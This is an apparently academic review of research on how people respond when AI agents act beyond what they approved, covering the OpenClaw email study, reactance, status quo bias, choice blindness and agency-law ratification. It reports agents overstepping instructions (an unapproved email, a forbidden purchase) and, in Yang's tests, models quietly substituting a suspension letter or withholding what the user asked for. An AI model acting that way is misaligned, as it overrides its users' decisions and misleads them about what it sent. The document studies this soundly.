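The students had agreed that an email should go to the professor, but they had not seen the message that would be sent under their names. OpenClaw acted before it was authorised only if the students had not also left the wording to it. Either way, the study is weak evidence about agents that act with no permission at all, and better evidence that people want to approve the finished message even after approving the general task.

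The schedule file is a clearer case of an agent doing something nobody requested, since the task was only to create a schedule. But fewer students mentioned it, and their average wish for approval in that task was only 2.55. If a lack of authorisation were the main cause of the discomfort, the file should have bothered students more than the email did. The effects of the act seem to matter more, since students can delete an unwanted file in a moment, but an email reaches the professor.

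The study cannot show which feature of the email made the difference, because only one task involved sending anything. Pochampally and colleagues suspect it was the combination of an irreversible act and an outside recipient. They also acknowledge that the email and the submission check differ in several ways, including the type of action and its social consequences. They classed both tasks as irreversible, but in the submission check OpenClaw only identified the right file and looked for missing materials. The student could still check the agent's answer before submitting anything. A fairer comparison would have had the agent submit the assignment.

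The email task also had the lowest success rating, so it is less clear than in the other tasks that the students thought the work was good. Some of the lost trust may have come from weaker emails. Students may also have given a lower success rating because the agent had sent the email too soon.

If every rating was a whole number, the published figures imply that at least six of the 20 students rated the email task a success and still wanted the agent to ask for approval. Only one set of ratings fits the average of 4.65 and standard deviation of 0.81 for the wish for approval: sixteen 5s, two 4s, one 3 and one 2. For success, the average of 3.70 and standard deviation of 1.17 require at least eight ratings of 4 or 5. Only two students rated the wish for approval below 4, so at least six of those eight must have given both a 4 or 5. The true number could be much higher, and Pochampally and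 colleagues write that most students considered the email adequate or good, but the averages alone don't show that nearly all students held both views.

Other features of the study make the reaction hard to interpret:

- Each rating came from a single question, and none asked about regret. The researchers inferred regret from the combination of good ratings and uneasy comments.
- The written question asked for the most confusing or risky aspect of each task. Sending an email unseen is an obvious answer, even for a student who was not upset.
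- Everyone did the email task second, so its effects are mixed up with those of order and novelty.
- No group used an agent that asked first. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in trust came from the missing question and how much from letting an agent write to a professor at all.

Pochampally and colleagues argue the real reaction is probably stronger, because the students knew the message was going to a test account. That is plausible, but students who know nothing is at stake may also give the answer that sounds most responsible.

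The study supports a narrower but still useful claim. Almost all of these students wanted to see an email before the agent sent it, including some who thought the task had gone well and at least one who had told the agent to send it. The study doesn't show that delegation regret is a separate emotion, or that it arises whenever an agent exceeds its authority. It also doesn't fully separate regret from the other two problems, because the students who found the schedule file were surprised by it, and those who rated the email poorly may have been reacting to its quality.

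In a related study, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people from outside computer science think aloud as they tried simple tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants generally completed the tasks and were impressed, but one of the five main problems the researchers found was that agents presume users' trust before establishing their credibility. This may help explain why people can be uncomfortable even when an agent does good work. OpenClaw behaved as if the student already trusted it to deal with the professor, when the student had only seen it find a date in a folder. A good email may earn the agent some trust for next time, but the student did not have that evidence when it acted.

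Shome and colleagues also found that the agents produced an overwhelming amount of communication, so an agent that explained and confirmed every step could solve one problem but overwhelm its users. The students' ratings suggest which actions are worth interrupting them to ask about. On average, they only moderately wanted OpenClaw to ask before searching a folder, but very strongly wanted it to ask before sending an email.

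### Reactance and the sense of agency

Psychological reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, may explain why someone would mind that an agent had done something they wanted anyway. According to Brehm, people who believe they are free to choose something become motivated to restore that freedom when someone threatens or removes it. The motive is stronger when the freedom matters more to them. A student who expected to decide when the email was ready has lost that choice, even if the agent sent it at the moment the student would have chosen.

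Another possibility is that the person loses their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome through their own actions. Someone who writes and sends an email experiences the message and its consequences as their own doing. If the agent writes and sends it, the student may feel more like a bystander, even though the professor will treat the email as the student's.

The two explanations are easy to confuse because both involve a loss of control, but they lead to different predictions:

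| Situation | If the cause is reactance | If the cause is a lost sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the email, asks, and sends it after the person clicks "yes" | Little discomfort, because the choice stayed with the person | Some discomfort may remain, because the person did very little |
| The person writes the email, and the agent sends it without asking | Strong discomfort, because the agent took away the final choice | Less discomfort, because most of the email is the person's own work |
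| The agent decides something the person never expected to decide | Little discomfort, because the person has lost no expected freedom | Discomfort is still possible |
| The person can easily undo the act | An urge to undo it, perhaps even if the result is good | No particular urge to undo it |

The students' demand for a confirmation step fits reactance fairly well, since confirmation would have given them back the final choice, but it also fits ordinary caution. The student who had told OpenClaw to send the email said they wanted to review it because they might have wanted to add or leave out some context. People reread their own emails for the same reason, and a person can want a preview without feeling that they have lost any freedom.

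Researchers could separate caution from reactance by showing people, after the agent has acted, that the email was exactly what they would have written. People who were only worried about mistakes should then be relieved, while those who resented losing the choice should still be annoyed. The case of the developer with the merged pull request doesn't distinguish the two, because he was still worried about what the agent might do to a different pull request, which is a sensible reason for caution.

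### When the agent makes the first move

Several experiments have tested how people respond when an agent starts the collaboration. Most of them measure self-threat, the feeling that something may damage one's positive view of oneself, rather than reactance or the sense of agency. Unrequested help can suggest that the person isn't competent enough to do the work alone.

*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers. Compared with help they had requested, help that the agent initiated increased developers' self-threat and made them less willing to accept it, but only when the agent was more competent than they were. If that result holds generally, better agents may provoke more of this discomfort, even when they do good work.

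Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, asked 92 people to imagine that they were taking longer than usual to write some code. In one version, they asked an agent called CoCreator to take over. In the other, CoCreator remarked on how long they were taking and offered to take over. Average satisfaction with the agent, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.23 when the person asked and 3.14 when the agent offered. Ratings of how much the agent undermined people's confidence in their own competence rose from 3.45 to 4.21.

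Satisfaction fell by about a point even though CoCreator, in both versions, waited for the person to type "YES" before acting. This may be partly because its offer began with a criticism, which a more tactful offer could have left out. In both versions, the person also gave up any chance to review the code before the agent shared it with the team, so the low satisfaction may partly reflect the offer's terms.

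Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024) found that unrequested help increased self-threat more when the task was important to the person's identity (*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*). A programmer may therefore feel more threatened by unrequested help with code than with a travel booking.

Pochampally and colleagues cite *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that people feel more control and satisfaction when they start the delegation themselves, and that delegation started by the system can trigger reactance. Diebel's thesis on the same line of research, *Facets of Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), instead explains people's reluctance through self-threat. When an agent offered to take over a task on its own initiative, people felt more self-threat and were less willing to accept.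 The effect was weaker when people felt they would keep a high level of control after handing over the task. Reactance could also explain this last finding, because a person who can still step in has lost less freedom.

All of these experiments concern offers, which a person can decline, so they can't show how people react once an agent has acted. But they suggest that some of the discomfort comes from the agent taking the initiative and would remain even if it had asked first.

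### Asking compared with acting

Two more recent experiments compared an agent that asks with one that goes ahead, and neither found much difference. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) gave 571 American workers a story about preparing a presentation with an AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version, the worker asked for help. In another, the add-on offered to work on some ideas and asked, "Would you like me to proceed?" In a third, it said it "took the liberty" of helping and attached a finished draft.

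Harari and Amir expected the offer of help to threaten workers' self-image less than the finished draft, because the offer left them some control. Both kinds of unrequested help produced more self-threat than requested help, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

In an earlier experiment with 761 workers, Harari and Amir found that unrequested help increased self-threat less when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from a human colleague. Average self-threat was 2.37 when people asked ChatGPT for help and 2.70 when ChatGPT offered it. With a colleague, it rose from 1.83 to 2.83. People found the AI more threatening than a colleague when they had asked for help, but not when they hadn't. Annoyance at an overeager agent may therefore have a lot in common with annoyance at an overeager colleague.

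Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, made the comparison that the email study lacked, and used a working system instead of a story. German employees used a chatbot to request a business trip for a fictional traveller. One version filed the request as soon as it had enough information, while the other first displayed the details and waited for confirmation. Participants then rated their trust and autonomy, and the chatbot's transparency, ease of use and usefulness.

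In the 462 cases analysed, the version accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the five ratings taken together (Pillai's trace 0.024, p = 0.047). No single rating, including trust and autonomy, differed significantly between the versions. The researchers ran the two versions in separate phases, so even the small combined difference could have another cause. With about 230 people in each group, they would probably have detected a drop in trust as large as the one in the students' email task.

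This makes it doubtful that people lose trust whenever an agent skips a confirmation, but it is consistent with the students' reaction to the email. The employees had been told to make the request and had the details of the trip in front of them, so the chatbot had little left to decide. OpenClaw chose the words that a professor would read. The PowerPoint add-on also made choices, but its draft went only to the worker, who could delete it. The students were troubled by an agent that both made a substantial choice and sent the result to someone else, and the agent did not do both in either experiment.

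The two experiments also did not measure the students' most striking response, the wish to be asked first. A person might trust a chatbot just as much after it files a travel request and still prefer that it had checked with them. To test this, researchers would need to give people the same email task with and without a preview, then ask separately about trust, regret and the wish to approve the action beforehand.

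The sense of agency remains the less tested explanation. In *Agency Over Time*, Sarraf and Iden (2026) propose a four-week experiment with an AI writing assistant that would vary who starts each interaction and how far the user can direct the assistant. They expect people to feel more agency when they start the interaction themselves, and expect being able to direct the assistant to reduce the loss of agency when they don't. The experiment's length is useful because the students' alarm came from their first 45 minutes with an unfamiliar agent, and it may fade, or turn into a habit of checking, as people learn what the agent does.

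## Why people keep decisions they did not make

The developer whose agent merged a pull request checked that the merge had done no harm. But people also keep results they haven't checked, and psychologists have found several reasons for this. People tend to prefer whatever is already in place, and to judge a decision by how it turned out. They can fail to notice when someone has replaced their choice, and they often go along with an automated system without checking it. Most of this research did not involve AI agents, so applying it to them requires some inference.

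### The act becomes the status quo

Before an agent acts, the user can compare several options. Afterwards, one of them is in place, and the user has to decide whether to change it. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) showed that this difference alone affects what people choose. In the study, 486 students answered questionnaires about hypothetical decisions. In one version of a question, the student had inherited money and chose between several investments. In another, a large part of the inheritance was already in one of those investments, and the student could leave it there or move it at almost no cost.

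Students usually chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often when nothing was in place, and least often when a different option was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations. If n is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is in place, then:

Share when it is the status quo: 0.17 + 0.83n

Share when another option is the status quo: 0.83n

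When two options are equally popular, 58.5% of people choose the one already in place. Being in place helps an unpopular option more in relative terms. If 10% of people would pick an option from a neutral list, about 25% keep it when it is already in place. If the same relationship held for edits made by AI agents, about 25% of users would keep an edit that 10% would have chosen themselves.

Real decisions showed a similar pattern. Only about 3% of Harvard employees changed their health plan each year. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 12% of recent enrollees. Some longer-standing members may have had good reasons to stay, such as keeping their doctor. The questionnaires exclude such reasons better, but the students who answered them had nothing at stake.

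Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two rounds, each with just over 300 online participants. They found the bias in decisions about a safety budget, an investment and a job, but little or none in the choice of a colour for a new car. They suggest this is because a buyer can change the colour with a word to the dealer and be certain of the result, whereas in the other cases people may imagine drawbacks to changing even if the question mentions none. Users may therefore be less inclined to keep what an agent has done when they can see that changing it is easy and safe.

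Participants in this replication had to identify the status quo correctly before they could choose, so the bias doesn't depend on overlooking it. A user can know exactly what an agent did and still keep the result because it is already in place.

Research on defaults points the same way. A default is an option that takes effect unless the person chooses another. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. In studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the datasets, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, but it varied greatly. Forty-six results were positive, ten were not statistically significant, and two were negative.

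People may keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, see it as the status quo, or find it easier to leave alone. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how far the design of each study they reviewed involved each of these explanations. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or like the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, but few studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Users could see an agent's completed act as both a recommendation and the status quo, since it shows what the agent judged best and is already in place. Users who distrust the agent may be less affected, because people follow defaults less when they distrust whoever set them.

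Researchers disagree about how far to rely on such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed studies of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. After correcting for the tendency to publish successful studies, they found no evidence that nudges work on average. Their average covers many kinds of nudge, not only defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own collection of studies for this bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warn that such checks are less reliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58 standard deviations, but this estimate is based on 14 observations and is compatible with anything from 0.17 to 1.00.

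In *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the research blogs Data Colada and Replication Index object to averaging such different studies, with or without a correction. The 27-point average is therefore a poor forecast of how many users will keep any particular act by an agent.

People may also keep a default because they would have chosen it anyway. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites a study of organ donation in which 82% of people agreed to donate when donation was the default, 79% when they had to choose for themselves, and 42% when the default was not to donate. Most people who kept the donation default would therefore have chosen to donate. But when the default was not to donate, 58% kept it, although only 21% chose not to donate when they had to decide. Nearly two thirds of the people who kept that default would apparently have chosen otherwise.

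### Judging the act by its outcome

If an unapproved act turns out well, people can judge the decision behind it to be better than it was. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) demonstrated this bias in five studies in which students judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students judged the doctor's thinking to be better if the operation succeeded than if the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

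Students were also more willing to let someone decide for them if that person's decision had turned out well. When Baron and Hershey asked, students said outcomes should not affect these judgements. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same bias in a preregistered replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

Learning from an outcome is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an agent makes good choices 95% of the time or 70% of the time. After one good result, the probability that the agent is the better kind rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. Baron and Hershey excluded this kind of learning by making clear that the students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had. Users of agents rarely know the odds so precisely, so a good result gives them some evidence that the agent is competent,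 but not that it had the authority to make the decision.

These studies can't show whether people confuse the quality of a decision with the right to make it, because the students rated only quality. At least some of the students whose agent emailed a professor distinguished the two, so a good outcome may remove a person's reason to undo an act without removing their objection to it.

### Failing to see that the choice has changed

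A person can also keep a substitute because they mistake it for their own choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues called this choice blindness in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead.

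People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. In the remaining cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings. When the researchers described such an experiment to people who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have detected the swaps.

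The same research group repeated the effect outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), 180 supermarket customers tasted pairs of jams or smelled pairs of teas, then sampled their preferred one again and explained the choice. When the researchers secretly gave them the other one instead, customers noticed no more than a third of the time. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 people rated statements about moral issues in a questionnaire, and the researchers secretly reversed two of the statements. When people read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement.

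One criticism is that these experiments exaggerate how little people know about their own choices. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but for some choices they first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. People then detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without that help. People who notice a swap may also say nothing, out of politeness or for fear of looking foolish. Johansson and colleagues interviewed everyone afterwards to try to identify such people, but this would miss anyone who also stayed silent in the interview.

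The experiments also deliberately deceived people, mostly about choices they had little reason to remember. When an agent replaces a user's decision, the user can usually see the change. But if it is one decision in a long document and the rest is as expected, the user can easily miss it.

### Going along with the system

People using automated systems may not look at the output at all, whereas people in the face experiment looked at the substitute but didn't recognise it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, even when other information is available. It is related to the complacency researchers discuss in pilots, but it also includes following a system's wrong advice.

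Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students do a simulated flying task that included monitoring gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, while students without one missed the same events 3% of the time. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always correct.

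Experience doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports that professional pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after a false message that it was on fire, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

Relying on a system that is usually right can be sensible, especially for someone with other things to do. Experiments that include several failures in a short session may make this reliance look worse than it is. The students also had to act on the aid's advice, whereas an agent's user may find that the agent has already acted. This probably makes the user less likely to check, because the work doesn't wait for their response.

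### The substituted cancellation letter

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) combined several of these conditions in an experiment with an AI assistant. Each of the 360 participants, all US adults, managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They ranked their three strongest reasons for supporting it, worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to six potential investors, and sent the letter. Sixteen days later in the story, the startup's lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to prepare a cancellation letter.

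Yang had written the assistant's replies in advance, and each participant received one of six at random:

| Condition | The assistant's reply | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Wanted suspension at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (60 people) | Drafted the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Soft resistance (62) | Reopened the decision, citing the person's top reason for investing | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
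| Neutral challenge (60) | Reopened the decision without citing their earlier work | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Consent (61) | Asked whether the person wanted its view or wanted to proceed | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Hard resistance (57) | Openly resisted acting at once, citing their earlier work | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Substitution (60) | Presented a letter that kept the investment pending, without saying so | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

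In the substitution condition, 45 people sent the suspension letter, seven sent a cancellation and eight sent nothing. People sent some letter almost as often as when the assistant complied (86.7% against 88.3%), so counting completed tasks would not have revealed a problem. In the four middle conditions, the assistant withheld its draft until the person repeated the instruction, then produced a correct one. Many people never repeated it. Everyone who sent a letter in these conditions sent a cancellation.

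Asking permission to give advice also had a drawback. In the consent condition, 37 of the 61 people chose to hear the assistant's view, and 67.6% of them then favoured suspension, compared with 41.7% of those who went ahead without hearing it. People chose whether to listen, so some of the listeners may already have been less certain.

Yang excluded another 125 completed sessions from a period when the survey platform was overloaded and people finished unusually fast. With those sessions included, 11.2% of people in the substitution condition sent a cancellation, so the exclusion made little difference. The imaginary investment is a more important limit, because participants could lose nothing by sending the wrong letter.

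The assistant replaced the decision in the letter but left it to participants, who had the full text on the screen, to approve and send it. Participants therefore had a chance to object, unlike the students whose professor was emailed, and most still sent the letter with the substituted decision.

Real models make such substitutions in at least some circumstances. In a separate test, Yang had six models discuss a stock-market flotation with a simulated founder, who decided to keep the company private and asked for an email to the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model wrote an email that only paused or delayed the flotation. It withheld the email in 45 runs and wrote what the founder had asked for in only 9. All the runs used the same scenario, so these figures don't show how often substitution happens in ordinary use.

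### Did the participants notice?

Yang states that the data cannot show whether the 45 people accepted the assistant's decision or failed to notice it. Participants reported their final intention only after sending the letter, and they were not asked what they thought the letter did.

Participants couldn't edit the letter, but they could send it, hold it or ask for changes once. The assistant corrected the letter only if the request said it should announce a withdrawal, so at least the seven people who sent a corrected letter must have noticed the problem. The eight who sent nothing may not have been objecting, since seven of the 60 people in the compliance condition also sent nothing.

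Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension. They may have agreed with the letter when they read it, or worked out what they wanted from having sent it, much as people in the face experiment explained choices they had not made. Some would have come to favour suspension anyway, as 26 of 60 people did when the assistant complied. If the same number in the substitution group would have done so, they account for at most 26 of the 45, and the other 19 or more were persuaded by the letter, overlooked the change or let it pass.

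The other 11 senders said that they still wanted to cancel. They may have missed the substitution, but some may instead have changed their minds after sending or answered the question carelessly. Some people evidently did so in the compliance condition, where nothing was substituted. There, 26 people said that they wanted suspension and only seven had sent nothing, so at least 19 of the 53 who sent a cancellation letter (36%) then said that they wanted something else. That is a higher proportion than the 11 in 45 (24%).

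Participants' ratings of the assistant are also ambiguous. On a seven-point scale, those who received the substitute rated how far the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57 on average, almost the same as the 2.52 when it complied. In the four conditions where it spoke up, the averages ranged from 4.02 to 5.00. People who overlooked the change would give low ratings, but so would people who saw it and liked it, because the assistant had quietly substituted a letter suspending the investment and had not questioned their decision.

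The experiment therefore shows that most people will send a substituted letter under these conditions, but not how many of them knew what they were sending.

### Telling agreement from silence

A person may keep a result for at least three reasons: they agree with it, they did not notice it, or they noticed it but found objecting too much trouble. The third is perhaps the least likely for the suspension letter, since one clear request would have corrected it. But a paid participant who wants to finish may let a fictional letter go, and someone who complained only about the wording received a tidier version of the same substitute.

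The three explanations predict different answers to some simple tests:

| Test | The person agrees | The person did not notice | The person noticed but found objecting too costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the letter after sending and ask what it tells the startup | "It suspends the investment" | "It cancels the investment" | "It suspends the investment" |
| Let another group object with a single click | Still sends it | Still sends it | Objects |
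| Point out the change and offer to swap the letter for free | Keeps it | Swaps it, if they still want to cancel | Swaps it |

Researchers must give the first test before anyone mentions a change and with the letter out of view, or people will find the substitution while answering. The test is still imperfect because memory can be wrong, as it was for the pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of fire. Researchers should also record what people want before they see the letter, to distinguish those who read it and change their minds, which is a form of acceptance, from those who overlook the substitution.

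The free swap also has a weakness, because the suspension letter is already the status quo by then and some people will keep it for that reason. A better comparison would give a separate group both letters side by side, without marking either as already written, as in the donation study where people had to choose for themselves. If 40% of the separate group chose suspension and 75% of the people offered the swap kept it, people's own preference for suspension could explain only about half of the kept letters.

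Yang suggests a related experiment that would offer the alternative separately, put it in the letter, or show it openly and ask the person to confirm it. If people sent the suspension letter just as often after confirming the change, overlooking the change could not be the main reason they sent it.

Agents' ordinary records contain much less. A coding log may show that a user kept an edit and, at best, whether they opened the changed file. A user who neither opened the file nor saw a summary of the edit can hardly have judged it. But a user who opened the file may still have missed the edit, and one who noticed it but gave up on changing it leaves the same log as one who approved. A click on a permission prompt is ambiguous in much the same way.

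## Approval after the fact and what it shows

Brokers, lawyers and other human agents also exceed their instructions, so courts have long had to distinguish agreement from silence. In the law of agency, which deals with the consequences, the principal is the person an agent represents, and a third party is anyone the agent deals with on the principal's behalf.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American rules, which many courts follow. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. If the agent lacked authority, the principal can later ratify the act by affirming it, which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority.

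### How ratification works

In *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, traces the rules to two aims that can conflict. Principals should be responsible only for acts they have really agreed to, but they should not be able to take unfair advantage of the third party while they decide.

A principal can ratify an act by saying so or by behaving in a way that implies consent, such as knowingly keeping the act's benefits. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person who knows of an obligation and accepts its benefit has tacitly ratified it. Cases in which someone objects but keeps the benefit are harder. In one Texas Supreme Court case, a dissenting judge would have held that a woman had ratified an agreement by accepting its benefits despite her earlier protest, but the majority did not agree.

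Silence alone does not normally count as ratification, even if the principal knows all the facts. It can count if the principal has dealt with the third party through the agent before, so that the third party would reasonably take silence as agreement. The effect of silence varies between legal systems. In Germany, a third party can demand an answer, and failure to reply within two weeks counts as refusal. In Belgium, a long silence counts as implied ratification. An early version of a set of common European contract principles treated a failure to reply as ratification, but a later version treated it as refusal.

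The principal must also know all the material facts, meaning those that would matter to the decision. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a principal does not ratify a purchase by using the goods if the principal sold them before learning that the agent had exceeded its authority.

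Consent must also be specific to the act. DeMott describes a man whose lawyer settled his claim over a car accident for $25,000 without his permission and disappeared with the money. The man then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by doing so, but the court declined to conclude this without more facts, because his paperwork with the fund included no statement that he approved the settlement.

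In most legal systems, principals cannot ratify only the parts of a deal they like, because that would hold the third party to a bargain it never made. A principal who ratifies a contract is also responsible for how the agent obtained it, including any false statements the agent made.

A ratified act takes effect from the time the agent acted. DeMott compares this to holding an option, since the principal can wait to see whether the deal turns out well before accepting it. Most legal systems therefore limit how long the principal can wait. Under the Restatement, a principal can no longer ratify once the third party has withdrawn or circumstances have changed so much that ratifying would be unfair to the third party.

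### An agent that buys a shirt

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it. Suppose that the shirt costs $28 and that the ordinary rules of agency apply. Whether the user has ratified the purchase depends on what they know and what they do:

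| What happens next | Has the user ratified the purchase? |
|---|---|
| The user learns all the facts and tells the retailer they will keep the shirt | Yes, expressly |
| The user knows that the agent disobeyed, and wears the shirt anyway | Probably, by conduct |
| The user thinks the shirt is a present and wears it | No, because they don't know about the purchase |
| The user agrees to keep the shirt without knowing that the agent also signed them up for a $9 monthly membership to get the price | Probably not, because the membership is a material fact |
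| The user wants the shirt but not the membership | Not unless the retailer agrees to separate them |
| The user knows about the order but leaves the parcel unopened for a month | Unclear, because silence alone is normally not enough |
| The retailer cancels the order before the user decides | No, because it is too late under the American rule |

If the user ratifies the purchase, the contract dates from the day of the order, so they pay $28 even if the shirt's price has since risen to $40.

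The second and third rows describe the same visible behaviour. Someone who saw the user wearing the shirt could not tell which applied, just as a coding log does not show whether a user who kept an edit had noticed it. The law deals with this mainly by requiring the party who claims ratification to prove it. South African courts are especially strict and accept conduct as ratification only if it has no other reasonable interpretation.

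A user who refuses to ratify a purchase may still be bound by it. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal has said or done leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. If the user had connected the agent to their shopping account, the retailer could argue that this made the order look authorised, since it would not have seen the instruction not to buy.

### Rules written for human agents

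The example assumes that an AI agent can be an agent in the legal sense, which is doubtful. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which both sides consent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts not to treat AI agents as legal persons, since the agents cannot pay damages or appear in court.

One solution is to treat the company that provides the AI as the legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a series of articles on AI agents that make purchases, suggests that a court might then ask whether the customer had ratified an act that went beyond the company's authority. But a provider is not much like a broker. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that several parties control an AI agent and each can build in preferences that conflict with the user's interests. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues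 that agency law does not yet have adequate tools for the "shadow principals" behind AI agents, but that lawyers should adapt the law rather than abandon it.

Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on systems that people cannot interpret and that make decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. The same features make ratification harder. A principal can learn the material facts about one unauthorised settlement, but can hardly do so for each of several hundred edits an agent makes in an afternoon.

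The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have enacted, provides a further protection. It lets a person reverse a transaction that resulted from an error if the automated system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. Stanford Law School adds in a later article in the series that a company cannot remove this right through its terms of service. If a customer gets a chance to correct an error and chooses not to, the company has a strong argument that the customer ratified the transaction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the right applies even when the user made the error. It is less clear that disobeying an instruction, as the agent did with the shirt, counts as an error of this kind.

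### Payment disputes and the AI AGENT Act

Anyone who disputes the charge for the shirt also has to prove what they authorised. Luitel explains that the retailer can show the order came through the user's account, the AI provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

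The cause is partly technical. When a user connects an agent to a shop, the shop issues an access token, a piece of data the agent presents to prove it may use the account. The user may have approved the token weeks earlier for purchases in general. The shop accepts the order because the token is valid, while the instruction about this shirt stays with the AI provider.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can read, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and that the user approve them before the agent starts. The provider would digitally sign these limits, and every later step would carry a reference number for the task. The retailer would check the limits at checkout and reject any order that breaks them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already records the limits a user approved, but it does not determine who bears the loss when something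 goes wrong.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5051, would require better records and let people appoint AI agents to act for them on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. The official record, last changed on 28 July, lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and a later analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as still pending there.

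Under the bill, agents and their providers would have to follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records. Users could not waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission would register providers and could penalise those that broke the rules. According to a summary of an earlier draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), agents would also have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation.

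The agent that bought the shirt would have broken the duty to follow instructions, and its provider might face a penalty. But as Davis Wright Tremaine point out, the bill does not address when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses from unauthorised acts. So the user might have better evidence but still not know whether they had to pay.

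### What people approve when an agent asks first

Ratification assumes that a person's "yes" expresses a judgement about the act. Little direct evidence exists on how people approve acts afterwards, but two recent studies examine what people approve when an agent asks first.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass.

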